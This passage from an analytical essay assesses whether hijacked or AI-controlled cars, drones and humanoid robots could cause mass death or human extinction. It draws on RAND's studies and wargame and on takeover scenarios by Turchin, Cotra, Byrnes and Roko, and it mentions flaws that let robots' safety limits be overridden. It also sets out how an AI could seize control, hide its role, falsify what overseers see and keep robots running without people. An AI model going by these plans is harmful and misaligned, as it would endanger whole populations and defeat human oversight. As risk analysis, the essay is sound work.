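One death per robot is still a very high rate. Drivers who deliberately ran people over on ordinary streets killed 0.8 people per attack, and armed drones in Ukraine kill about 0.03 to 0.04 people per mission. If home robots were as lethal as those drones, the toll would be 14 million to 20 million. A sleeping family is an easier target than a soldier who expects an attack, so the rate for home robots might be higher, but no evidence supports one death per robot.

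The calculation also needs four conditions to hold at once.

- **Common software.** One attack has to reach nearly all the robots. The market is concentrated enough to make this conceivable, since two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, ship about three-quarters of all humanoids. Different makers might also use the same AI. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, told The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that the company wants to build "the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". If one AI controlled most robots and turned out to be hostile, it wouldn't have to hack them at all.
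- **Enough strength.** The robots must be able to kill an adult. Makers could keep home robots small and light, as the G1 is, but customers will want machines that can carry shopping or help an elderly parent out of bed, and a robot that can lift a person can also injure one.
- **Surprise.** The robots have to strike before their owners hear about attacks elsewhere. When it is 3 a.m. in China, it is night across most of Asia, where more than half of humanity lives, but people in Europe, Africa and the Americas are mostly awake. Those who heard the news in time could lock the robot in a room, knock it over or switch it off.
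- **No independent safety limits.** Nothing outside the attacker's control can stop the robot or limit its force. A switch that physically cuts power to the motors would be such a limit, and so would motors too weak to cause serious injury.

The last condition is a concern with current robots. The researchers at the Chaos Computer Club unlocked movements that Unitree's software forbids on its consumer models, so software limits may last only until somebody changes the software. Modern Robotics & A.I. also reports three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it and operate its emergency stop, and another could prevent the real operator from regaining control. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix.

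凤凰网 reports that DeepMind tested its models with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones, and that its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, up from 82 per cent for an earlier model. This resistance helps when somebody tries to talk a robot into doing harm, but not when an attacker replaces the robot's AI or when that AI is itself the attacker.

The next table shows how much each condition matters. The reduced values are illustrative, except for AGIBOT's 43 per cent share of the market in the first half of 2026.

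| What changes | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Nothing: a billion robots, half able to act, one death each | 500 million |
| The attack reaches only a maker with 43% of the market | 215 million |
| Only robots near sleeping people succeed, and half of humanity is asleep | 250 million |
| The robots are so weak that only one attack in ten kills | 50 million |
| Nine in ten robots have a limit that the attacker cannot override | 50 million |
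| All four of these changes | about 1.1 million |

Any one of the changes keeps the toll well below a global catastrophe, and all four together cut it by a factor of more than 400. But 1.1 million deaths would still be a national disaster, and far more than all the humanoids of 2026 could cause. Home robots could therefore cause far more than local mass-casualty damage even if most of the safeguards worked.

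### Why the objection from small numbers may not last

The strongest reason to doubt that a robot uprising could happen in 2026 is that there are hardly any robots. This objection holds only while sales stay low, and companies are spending heavily to increase them. It would no longer apply if humanoids became as common as cars.

Most of the other objections don't depend on the size of the fleet. Owners would still resist, news would travel faster than the attack, and the robots would need charging and repair. Cars are already that common, yet even hacking every vehicle in the world would fall far short of a global catastrophe, because a large N can't make up for a low k and a low share of machines able to act.

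A larger fleet also helps defenders. When millions of people own a product, security researchers pay more attention to it, regulators write rules for it, and owners learn from early accidents where the off switch is. But familiarity makes people careless, and many will keep a robot in their bedroom once it has worked safely for five years.

The objection that robots are clumsy or weak is the most likely to fail along with the objection that there are too few of them, because the improvements that would persuade people to buy a billion robots would also make each one more dangerous. Limiting the damage would then depend mostly on warning, resistance and physical limits. Of these, makers and regulators can settle only the physical limits in advance, and they would have to do so early, because nobody could refit a billion robots quickly.

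## How long machines last without people

A hijacked fleet can do harm only while it keeps working. Its need for people to repair machines, make their parts and keep the power on is much harder to overcome than short battery life, which critics of robot-uprising stories usually point to. Most camera drones and some humanoids would run out of power within an hour or two, but engineers are already solving that problem.

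### The first hours and days

Cars last longest. The median electric car of model year 2024 can go 455 km on a full charge, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *FOTW #1375, December 30, 2024* (2024). The median petrol car of model year 2021 could go about 650 km on a full tank, according to the department's *FOTW #1221, January 17, 2022* (2022). At 30 km/h, a plausible average in a city, the electric car would run for about 15 hours and the petrol car for almost 22, though few cars would have a full battery or tank when the attack began. DJI lists a maximum flight time of 51 minutes for its Mavic 4 Pro camera drone, measured in windless conditions.

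Humanoid robots fall in between. The Unitree G1 runs for one to two hours in active use, according to Robotics Center's *The State of Humanoid Robots in 2026*. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists four hours for its factory humanoid, or two with heavy lifting. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* reports five hours for the Figure 03.

These working times limit how many people each machine can kill (k). For ten million machines to kill 820 million people, each must kill 82 on average. The table shows how often each would have to kill someone to reach 82 on one charge.

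| Machine | Working time (T) | One death needed every |
|---|---|---|
| Mavic 4 Pro drone | 51 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Unitree G1 | 1.5 hours | 66 seconds |
| Atlas | 4 hours | 2.9 minutes |
| Figure 03 | 5 hours | 3.7 minutes |
| Median electric car at 30 km/h | 15 hours | 11 minutes |

The truck driver in Nice killed people at a higher rate than any of these, but only for four minutes and in a dense crowd. The car's rate looks the most achievable, but the car would have to sustain it for 15 hours, long after people nearby had heard the news and gone indoors.

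Recharging lengthens T, but most of these machines need somebody to plug them in. Even with a helper, a Mavic with one battery would spend less than a third of its time in the air, because charging the battery inside the drone takes 115 minutes. At least one robot, Atlas, can already keep itself powered without help. It walks to a charging station and swaps its own battery in three minutes. A battery lasts at least two hours and charges in an hour and a half, so with one spare an Atlas can work around the clock as long as the station has electricity. Atlas is also far more dangerous than a G1, because it weighs 90 kg and can lift 50 kg.

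Losing communications could stop an attack before the batteries run out. In a city, DJI's radio link reaches about 1.5 to 6 km when nothing blocks it and at most 700 metres behind buildings, so an attacker on another continent would have to work through equipment near the drone or load instructions in advance. Cars also depend on a communications link. Axios reported that the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 also knocked out mobile networks, and several experts suspected that Waymo's cars had lost contact with their remote assistants.

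The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered that explanation and two others. The cars might have rejected the assistants' suggestions, or the company might have handled the queue of requests so badly that delays caused more delays. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone would have had to free them in the right order. An AI controlling the fleet could answer thousands of requests at once and plan that order, but only with a working network. Malicious software inside each car would keep running without a connection, though it would cope less well with barricades its author had not foreseen.

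A Waymo can't drive off with a door ajar, according to Euronews' *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (2026), so anyone could stop a hijacked one by opening a door, unless the attacker had removed that rule from its software. Waymo expects its future cars to have automatic doors. Like the self-swapping battery, these doors save money by removing a small human job, and each such improvement also makes a hijacked machine less dependent on people.

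Damage and human resistance shorten T for every machine, and the need to recharge makes resistance easier. If a car or robot has to return to a charger, people who know where the charger is can wait there with tools or switch off the power.

### Weeks and months without repairs

Machines that survived the first days would need spare parts and somebody to fit them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* provides some of the better evidence on wear. The company's previous humanoid worked in a car factory for more than 1,250 hours over six months, equivalent to 52 days without a break. It had few hardware failures, most often in the forearm. The arms and hands that make a humanoid useful are therefore among the first parts to break. CleanTechnica (2025) explains that dexterous ones pack many small motors, sensors and cables into a tight space, and that every extra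 joint adds places that can wear or drift out of adjustment.

If robots break down at random after an average of L days and nobody repairs them, the share still working after t days is

**e^(−t ÷ L)**

| Average time to breakdown (L) | Working after 30 days | After 180 days | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1% | almost none | none |
| 60 days | 61% | 5% | almost none |
| One year | 92% | 61% | 14% |

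In a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee uses a robot that lasts only a week as an example of one that nobody could run profitably (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). The second row is roughly Figure's 1,250 hours at 20 hours a day. Robots would probably last longer than that in a factory, where Figure's had few failures in that time, and less long on a street where people are throwing things at them. The last row is a guess at how long good future robots would last, and even most of these would no longer be working after two years.

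Robots could last longer without people if they repaired each other. Boston Dynamics' Atlas has modular parts that a customer can replace on site, and the company advertises that a skill one Atlas learns can be shared with the whole fleet, so a hundred thousand robots could learn to replace a forearm almost as quickly as one. But they would need a supply of new parts. A humanoid contains about 3.5 kg of rare-earth magnets, and China makes 94 per cent of the world's supply, according to IIoT World. An AI that controlled every robot in Europe or America would still depend on Chinese factories, which it might not control. It could strip some robots to repair others, but the fleet would keep shrinking.

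The power grid matters even more. An AI that blacked out a country to paralyse its defenders would also shut off the chargers and most petrol pumps that its machines need. Any data centre it runs on would stop once the emergency generators ran out of fuel. Killing the technicians who maintain the grid would have the same effect more slowly. The research group AI Impacts points out that a grid has countless parts that break, and that people run the plants, make the replacements and install them.

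A government that was losing control of its streets could cut power to the districts where the hijacked machines were charging. Hospitals and waterworks would suffer badly, but people can live without electricity for a while, whereas the machines can't recharge without it. In a contest lasting weeks, cutting the power would favour the defenders unless the attacker held sites with their own generators or solar panels.

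### Replacing people before killing them

Over years, an AI would have to maintain its own computers as well as its fleet. This is central to Turchin's argument in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He writes that an AI could kill everybody without robots, but it would then stop running too, because nobody would be left to supply its electricity. To outlast humanity, it would first have to build machines that can do the work of the people who keep it running.

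Turchin sets several conditions for doing this safely. The machines must stay hidden until the final attack, which must kill everyone too quickly for retaliation. They must run without human help, and the AI must be able to build them fast. They should also give the AI more computing power, or rival AIs will soon catch up. He thinks a conventional robot industry would fail because people would see and attack it before it was complete. He thinks nanotechnology, meaning microscopic robots that copy themselves and build things atom by atom, could meet all the conditions. The two possible exceptions he allows are living organisms that an AI programs to carry out tasks, which he regards as a variety of nanotechnology, and a takeover in a fully robotised world where every household already owns a robot.

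Many people doubt that such nanotechnology is possible, so Turchin also describes a slower route without it. An AI secretly takes power in one country behind human leaders, builds a robot industry there, and then attacks the rest of the world with weapons of mass destruction and drones. Humanoid robots would operate machinery designed for people rather than serve as weapons. He expects chip factories to be the main difficulty and suggests the build-up might take about a year, although the industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy.

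A year looks far too short to go from about 54,000 humanoids to 100 million. The number would have to double about 11 times, or once every five weeks. Shipments have recently been doubling about every six months, and at that pace the increase would take more than five years. A longer build-up gives other countries more time to notice, which strengthens Turchin's point about visibility.

But secrecy may not be necessary. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to maintain its power supply and buildings, then mine quartz, make chips and build new data centres. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate all of this as soon as AI can do the work, because they want to produce more at lower cost. If she is right, ordinary business could produce Turchin's fully robotised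 world. The robot industry will be visible, but nobody will bomb it, because its owners will be making money from it.

Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, while Lee stresses poor hands, high energy use and expensive repairs. He also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because a simple machine with a human helper is cheaper than a humanoid. The remaining tasks are scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile, for example, would still need a person on site.

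Playground measured a sharp improvement in robot control in late 2026, which supports Cotra on that point but doesn't address the problem of worn elbow joints. Lee also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have recently surged in the way he described, though from a very small base.

Lack of know-how is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the skill is held by people who each know one machine. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on those jobs by then, or that AI will be good enough to learn them by trial and error. AI Impacts adds that an AI could be sure of its skills only by testing them, and that people would notice an AI practising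 chipmaking and grid maintenance much more easily than a hidden motive. That argument is weaker if people are paying the AI to do those jobs.

### Rebuilding from a few robots

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an AI would not need a complete industry on the day people die. He imagines everyone dropping dead and leaving behind one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots that it operates remotely. The robots collect another chip and panel to run a second AI, and more robots are built from salvaged parts. Homes and data centres contain a vast stock of chips, and solar panels last about 30 years. Making new chips would be slow, but with no competitors and plenty of time, the AI could use simpler and less efficient methods than today's factories.

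Critics replied that robots, chips and panels all depend on long supply chains and would stop working within weeks or months of a collapse. They also argued that the grid would fail within days and that rebuilding could not continue without power. The argument about power holds for an AI that relies on the grid, but not for one with its own panels. After Byrnes pointed out that his panels were not connected to the grid, one critic conceded this and accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

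A rough calculation supports Byrnes on power. The Figure 03's battery holds 2.3 kWh and lasts five hours, so the robot uses about 460 watts, or 11 kWh a day if it runs nonstop. An ordinary 400-watt panel yields very roughly 1.8 kWh a day. Two robots and one AI chip that draws a kilowatt, including cooling, could therefore run on about 25 panels, plus batteries for the night. That many panels would fit on the roof of a large house.

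The result depends heavily on how much computing the AI needs. If it can run on one chip, the solar panels on one roof are enough. If it needs 10,000 chips at a kilowatt each, it needs more than 130,000 panels, the wiring and cooling of a data centre, and far more than two robots to maintain them. AI Impacts estimates that an AI chip lasts five to seven years, while defenders of the rebuilding argument expect chips to last decades if they are used gently or kept in storage. Both estimates could be right, because data centres run their chips hard. An AI that runs on one chip could keep replacing it with existing chips for a very long time, while one that needs a full data centre would have to start making chips much sooner.

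Wear is the other main uncertainty. A population of robots grows only if each one, on average, builds more than one successor before it breaks beyond repair:

**R = b × L, and R must be greater than 1**

Here b is the number of new robots that one robot builds per day and L is its working life in days. For the population to grow, a robot that lasts 60 days has to build another in less than 60 days, while also finding parts and looking after the panels. Sceptics doubt that robots could do this, because those made from scrap would be less reliable than the originals, and building them would wear out the originals. Both effects lower R with each generation. If R falls below 1 and stays there, the population dies out even if it starts with a million robots.

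If R is above 1, a larger starting number mainly reduces the risk that the robots die out by chance. In the simplest model, where robots build new robots and break down at random, the chance that n robots die out is (1 ÷ R)ⁿ. With R = 2, the chance is 25 per cent for two robots and about 0.1 per cent for ten. An AI that started with thousands of humanoids in factories would therefore have far better odds than one that started with Byrnes's two robots. The model leaves out shared problems, such as a shortage of one part that every robot needs.

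Today's robots probably have an R close to zero when AI controls them. In simulated tests in 2026, the best language models could hardly load a dishwasher, let alone build a robot. The robots' hardware may be less of an obstacle, since cheap student-built robots can cook and clean when a skilled person steers them remotely. Byrnes's argument is about an AI that can steer robots at least as well as such a person, and it grows stronger as people install more panels and buy more robots.

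His scenario also starts with everyone dead. If an attack instead killed 99 per cent of humanity, about 82 million people would be left, and a few with hammers could stop the rebuilding at a single site. An AI in 2026 that killed almost everyone would therefore very probably doom itself. A later AI might survive if it needs little computing power, its robots can build their own replacements from scrap, and the surviving people can't find or reach it.

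None of this restrains an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. AI Impacts accepts this, but adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. A commenter there complained that the group overstated the AI's difficulties because it had not tried to solve them from the AI's point of view. That complaint is fair for the longer run, when a capable AI could prepare for years, but weaker for a sudden attack with whatever robots exist at the time.

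### Robots as a workforce

An AI needs to be self-sufficient before it kills everyone, but not before it takes control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. The world's 54,000 or so humanoid robots could not replace them. Even if each robot did the work of three people because it never slept, together they would replace only about 160,000 workers, which is less than 1 per cent of the number needed even if that number is as low as 20 million.

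Until there are many more robots, people are the obvious source of labour. Lee thinks a group of people wearing cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could do the same jobs at a reasonable cost, although he hopes they would refuse. Waymo already finds people for small physical jobs through an app. The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open* describes an offer to a DoorDash driver of $6.25 to shut a car door, plus $5 for proof that it was done.

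Every robot that can do such work reduces the number of people an AI needs. Cotra thinks it matters greatly for takeover whether that number is a million or a thousand, because an AI might find a thousand people who would join it willingly or whom it could coerce. This makes seized civilian robots more valuable than their low lethality suggests. Boston Dynamics sells Atlas for tending machines, sorting parts and filling orders, which power stations and robot factories also need done. A robot that takes two minutes to plan its next movement would be too slow to fight well, but it could still do maintenance such as changing a filter. Driverless lorries could bring the parts, and camera drones could inspect the power lines.

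An AI that used home robots as weapons would lose them as workers. A robot that attacks its owner may kill one person, but people will soon smash it, lock it up or cut its power, and do the same to millions of harmless robots of the same model. An AI that expected to need those robots for years would have good reason to leave them doing housework during the struggle for power and put them to work in its factories after it won.

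## RAND's study of what extinction would take

An AI that no longer needed human workers could still fail to kill everyone. RAND, an American research institute, examined this problem in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025). Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study at length.

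The three routes to extinction in the study are nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, which here means heating the planet on purpose. Hijacked cars, drones and robots are not among them, though the disease scenario mentions robots and drones as possible means of producing or spreading a pathogen. The study's reasoning about who would survive still applies to hijacked fleets.

### A hypothesis to disprove

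The three researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They did not estimate the probability of extinction because they doubted that such figures help governments reduce the risk.

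The team could refute the hypothesis by finding one convincing scenario, but finding all three scenarios unconvincing wouldn't confirm it, because an AI might use a method that nobody on the team thought of.

RAND defined extinction as the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilisation did not count. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) has a broader scope, covering events that kill "all or almost all" humans. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) explains that "existential risk" also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

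Extinction would take far more deaths than a global catastrophe, for which killing one person in ten is enough. Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If 5,000 were enough, an attacker would have to leave fewer than one survivor in every 1.6 million people.

### Nuclear weapons, disease and greenhouse gases

RAND considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear war: a government gives AI a role in launch decisions, an AI deceives officials with false messages or technical data, or an AI breaks into the control systems. The team found "no plausible way" for any of these to end in extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

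Nuclear war is still a serious risk, and not everyone accepts that people would survive it. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), a study in the Lancet lists both malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, but rates each as unlikely.

RAND was less sure about pandemics, and could neither determine whether they were a likely extinction risk nor rule them out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people. Vermeer thinks several pathogens together could probably come close to killing everyone they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. The AI would then have to find those communities and kill them another way.

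Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could leave nowhere habitable, whereas people could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles. RAND calls this "a true extinction threat", but adds that it is unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

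RAND also thought that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill nearly everybody. Even a surviving population large enough to recover might die out in the next natural disaster, because it would be far more vulnerable than today's.

### Four things an AI would need

The study lists four requirements that apply to all three routes. The AI must aim to cause extinction. It must gain control of the physical systems that do the damage, such as weapons or chemical plants. It must both persuade people to help it and hide what it is doing until it has succeeded. And it must keep running without people, because some would survive a collapse and it would still have to kill them. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but that somebody could plausibly create one with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

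The last requirement also comes up in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps opinions about AI risk. One optimist there argues that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself.

The first requirement is more doubtful. RAND's position makes sense for the three routes it studied, since nobody makes hundreds of millions of tonnes of a dangerous gas in secret by accident. But an AI could also kill everyone as a side effect of covering the planet with industry for its own purposes, which is not one of those routes. Ryan Greenblatt considers this a more likely cause of extinction than the struggle for power.

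### Whom a seized fleet would miss

RAND's reasons for expecting survivors apply even more strongly to hijacked machines than to nuclear weapons or disease. If hijacked machines somehow killed everyone in Europe and North America, which have half the world's vehicles, about 6.9 billion people would be left, roughly the world's population in 2010.

Even in countries full of machines, cars and most drones couldn't reach people indoors, and a home robot could threaten only the homes and streets near its owners. Villages with few connected machines would be in little danger. On Tristan da Cunha, a South Atlantic island with a few hundred inhabitants and no airport, the only machines that could attack anyone are those already there.

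Simple probability shows why scattered settlements matter so much. If there are m isolated communities and each has an independent chance p of escaping, the chance that none escapes is

**(1 − p)^m**

If there were 1,000 communities and each had a 1 per cent chance of escape, the chance that all of them would die is about 0.004 per cent, or one in 23,000. On average, ten would survive. If each had 500 people, there would be 5,000 survivors, about the number RAND thinks the species needs, provided they could find each other.

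The formula assumes that the outcome in each valley is independent of the outcomes in the others. That is a fair assumption for a seized fleet, because cars that reach one valley don't help other cars reach the next. It fails for geoengineering, because the same gases heat every valley at once. A very infectious disease falls in between, because it spreads with people but only as far as they travel.

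A disease also multiplies. If every infected person infects two others, a single case could in theory grow to more than the world's population in 33 rounds, although in practice immunity and isolation would slow it long before that. Malicious code can similarly copy itself from machine to machine, but the number of machines limits its spread. People who survive an attack don't pass it on to others, so each killing still requires a machine next to the victim.

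The table compares the routes. The warning times are rough judgements, not RAND's figures.

| Route | Reach | Dependence on human help | Warning time | Harm after the first strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most countries, through fallout and cold as well as blast | High: people control the weapons | Minutes to hours | Yes, mainly through failed harvests |
| Disease | Most people, but not isolated groups | High, unless capable robots exist | Days to weeks before people understand it | Yes, it spreads by itself |
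| Geoengineering | Everyone | High: large factories for years | Years, if anyone is monitoring the gases | Yes, for centuries |
| Seized fleet | People near connected machines | Low at first, then high for charging and repair | None for the first victims, minutes to hours for the rest | Only while the machines work, apart from shortages |

The fleet's main advantage is that it needs little human help at the start, because people have already built, charged and positioned the machines. This advantage helps in a sudden attack but not in a long one.

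Hijacked civilian machines would be poor at hunting down the communities that could survive RAND's disease scenario by isolating themselves. Remote communities have the fewest machines nearby, and RAND expects the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people have died. Long-range machines with their own power supply would do better, but an AI would have to build those on purpose.

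Seized vehicles aren't among the usual doomsday scenarios either. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) introduces the subject with an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and a planet covered in paper clip factories.

### Control first, killing later

All of this assumes that an AI tries to kill people while they can still fight back. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI could take control first. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength, and disable enough of the other side's defences, to make resistance seem pointless. An AI that had gained control this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any period.

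In the discussion below the article, a defender of this argument added that there would be "no hurry", because people who have lost control will probably never get it back. Whoever rules a population can make part of it kill the rest without advanced technology, as past genocides have shown.

The argument is a good one, and it weakens RAND's four requirements considerably.

| RAND's requirement | Before the AI has control | After it has control |
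|---|---|---|
| Aim of causing extinction | Needed for a long, deliberate effort | Perhaps not needed, if people die as a side effect |
| Control of physical systems | The AI must break in or deceive someone | It already has this |
| Persuasion and secrecy | Needed until the attack succeeds | Hardly needed, since nobody can stop it |
| Running without people | Needed at once | Needed eventually, with years to prepare |

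Dispersal also offers less protection, because an AI that rules the world can take decades to search every island.

But under this argument, an AI would still face the difficulty of gaining control. Readers complained that the Observatory had changed the question from extinction to loss of control, and that it should have described a concrete strategy that RAND overlooked. The Observatory suggests some ways to gain control, such as manipulating what people believe or hiring them with stolen money, but admits that all this is speculative. It also objects, fairly, that RAND had no reason to assume an AI would stick to three methods, but this doesn't show that a fourth method exists.

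Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current AI systems incapable of winning control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Axios also cites recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

### How many deaths make a country surrender?

The Observatory's main example is Rotterdam, where a German air raid in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or one in every 7,800 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. At the same rate, about 43,000 deaths would be enough to make the United States surrender, and about a million would be enough for the world.

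Seized machines might be able to kill that many. At the higher of the two death rates for a mass car hack, an attack on every connected car in the United States in 2019 would have killed about 50,000 people. If the rate from Rotterdam were a reliable guide, hijacked cars could lead to a takeover without coming close to a global catastrophe.

The Dutch surrender after the bombing of Rotterdam isn't a reliable guide. By then the Dutch army had been fighting for four days, German troops held the southern side of the city, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Later that year the Luftwaffe began bombing British cities, in a campaign that killed more than 40,000 civilians, about one in 1,200 of the population. That is more than six times the rate in Rotterdam, yet Britain did not surrender. The obvious difference is that Germany had an army in the Netherlands and none in Britain.

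Whether a country surrenders seems to depend less on deaths than on whether the attacker can occupy it afterwards and whether its leaders believe that fighting on will make things worse. Owners would soon disconnect or wreck a hijacked fleet, so an AI that threatened a second attack with the same cars would be bluffing unless it had something else in reserve. The country would also need someone to surrender to, so an AI that hid its role could spread fear but could not demand anything.

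The Netherlands regained its freedom after five years because other countries kept fighting. A worldwide takeover would leave no outside ally, so the Observatory's point about permanence is stronger than its example suggests.

### Could seized machines police the survivors?

Holding territory means searching buildings, guarding sites and arresting people for years. Cars can't do any of this. They can block or patrol a road, but anyone can stop them by piling rubble across it at night. Drones can watch a street but can't detain anyone.

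Humanoids could in principle do more, but there are too few of them. A common military rule of thumb is that keeping order in an unstable country takes about 20 soldiers and police officers per 1,000 inhabitants. On that basis, the United States would need about 6.8 million and the world about 164 million. If each of today's 54,000 or so humanoids were as good as a soldier, which is doubtful, they could police about 2.7 million people, roughly the population of Chicago, or more if they worked around the clock.

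A billion home robots would be enough to guard the population, with about 122 for every 1,000 people, six times the rule of thumb. But each robot would recharge in the home of the family it was guarding, so the AI would have to keep the power on in every house and stop people from unplugging their guards. To do that, it would already need firm control of the country.

Occupiers short of guards have often used local people. Germany ran the occupied Netherlands largely through the existing Dutch civil service and police. An AI could try the same, using seized cameras to show its human helpers who was meeting whom. The machines would only have to watch, but the AI would depend on its helpers, who could change sides.

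Driverless lorries could give an AI another kind of power over survivors. If they carried most of a country's food, the AI could stop deliveries to any town that disobeyed. The threat would work only where people had no lorries they could drive themselves, so it is weak today and would grow as driverless lorries replaced those with drivers' controls.

### RAND on hijacked robots

Four months after the extinction study, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) dealt directly with hijacked cars, drones and robots in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*. They warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. An individual attacker, they say, might cause one mass-casualty event and an organised group several, while a hostile state could wage "general warfare" with people, AI and robots together. They think a misaligned AI could also coordinate large-scale attacks.

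The paper describes a threat to American national security, "if not humanity", but gives no total death toll. Its most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which machines carry explosives to fuel stores while other vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports account for a third of the country's container capacity. Even if all of those people died, the toll would be less than an eight-hundredth of the deaths needed for a global catastrophe. The attack would also require a supply of explosives.

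Vermeer and colleagues point out that robots already far outnumber the federal government's civilian and military staff. This comparison is a poor guide to who would win, because it counts warehouse robots and small drones, and because officials would not be the only people resisting. Their point about repairs is more worrying. If robots have taken over maintaining infrastructure, there may be too few trained people left to restore it after an attack, so the damage could outlast the machines that caused it.

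RAND has also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The fifty participants, about a third of them current or former government officials, played the American president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, an unknown attacker seizes autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents, which have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories.

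The exercise shows how an opening strike could help an AI without killing many people, but it can't show that such an attack is feasible, because its designers decided in advance that it would work. The players wanted to shut down the affected machines but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. Many of the machines might come from foreign companies, and some players thought the off switches would have to be physical in case software commands no longer worked. Many players also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

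The players' preferred response depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was behind it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not do both, and in the scenario it took a week to find out who was responsible.

A real AI might gain more from that week than from anything the cars did. The delay is believable, since OpenAI did not know about its own agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

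## What takeover stories do with machines

RAND's exercise is unusual because it begins with hijacked cars and drones. In most published stories of AI takeover, the AI either never uses civilian machines against people or does so only after it has won by other means.

### Robot butlers in an automated world

The essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (Roko, 2023), posted on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the clearest case that an AI could take over using ordinary machines. Roko was answering sceptics such as the economics writer Noah Smith, who saw no plausible way for chatbots to end humanity. Others had replied to such doubts by suggesting that an AI could use microscopic robots. Roko thought modest improvements in drones, robots, cyberweapons and biological weapons would be enough for an AI that could plan well and use them together. The title contrasts Skynet, the AI that sends robot soldiers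 against people in the Terminator films, with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while the technicians' screens showed false readings.

In the story, a company uses an AI as an adviser, and the AI quietly gains control of the company. It breaks into rival laboratories' systems and installs copies of itself, which everybody believes are separate AIs. It then persuades one laboratory to let it build drones and robots, which sell well because they are useful. Within a few years the United States, China and Russia all depend on them for their economies and armed forces. By then the AI also controls what human experts see when they try to check on it.

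The killing starts only after all this, and Roko offers several versions of it. Military drones might turn on people, or a virus might kill them. If most homes have a 3D printer, the printers might all make attack drones at once. Or everyone might own a robot butler, and the butlers might attack people with knives. He doesn't choose between these, because he thinks humanity has already lost by this point.

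The butlers count as seized machines, but the AI never has to break into them because it oversaw their design. The printers are more like small weapons factories that people install in their own homes.

The outcome depends almost entirely on what the AI controls before the attack. A billion home robots could in theory kill 500 million people, but only if they shared software, were strong enough to kill, struck by surprise and had safety limits the attacker could override, if they had any. In Roko's scenario, a single AI can arrange all four conditions and also commands the armies and power stations that would otherwise help the survivors.

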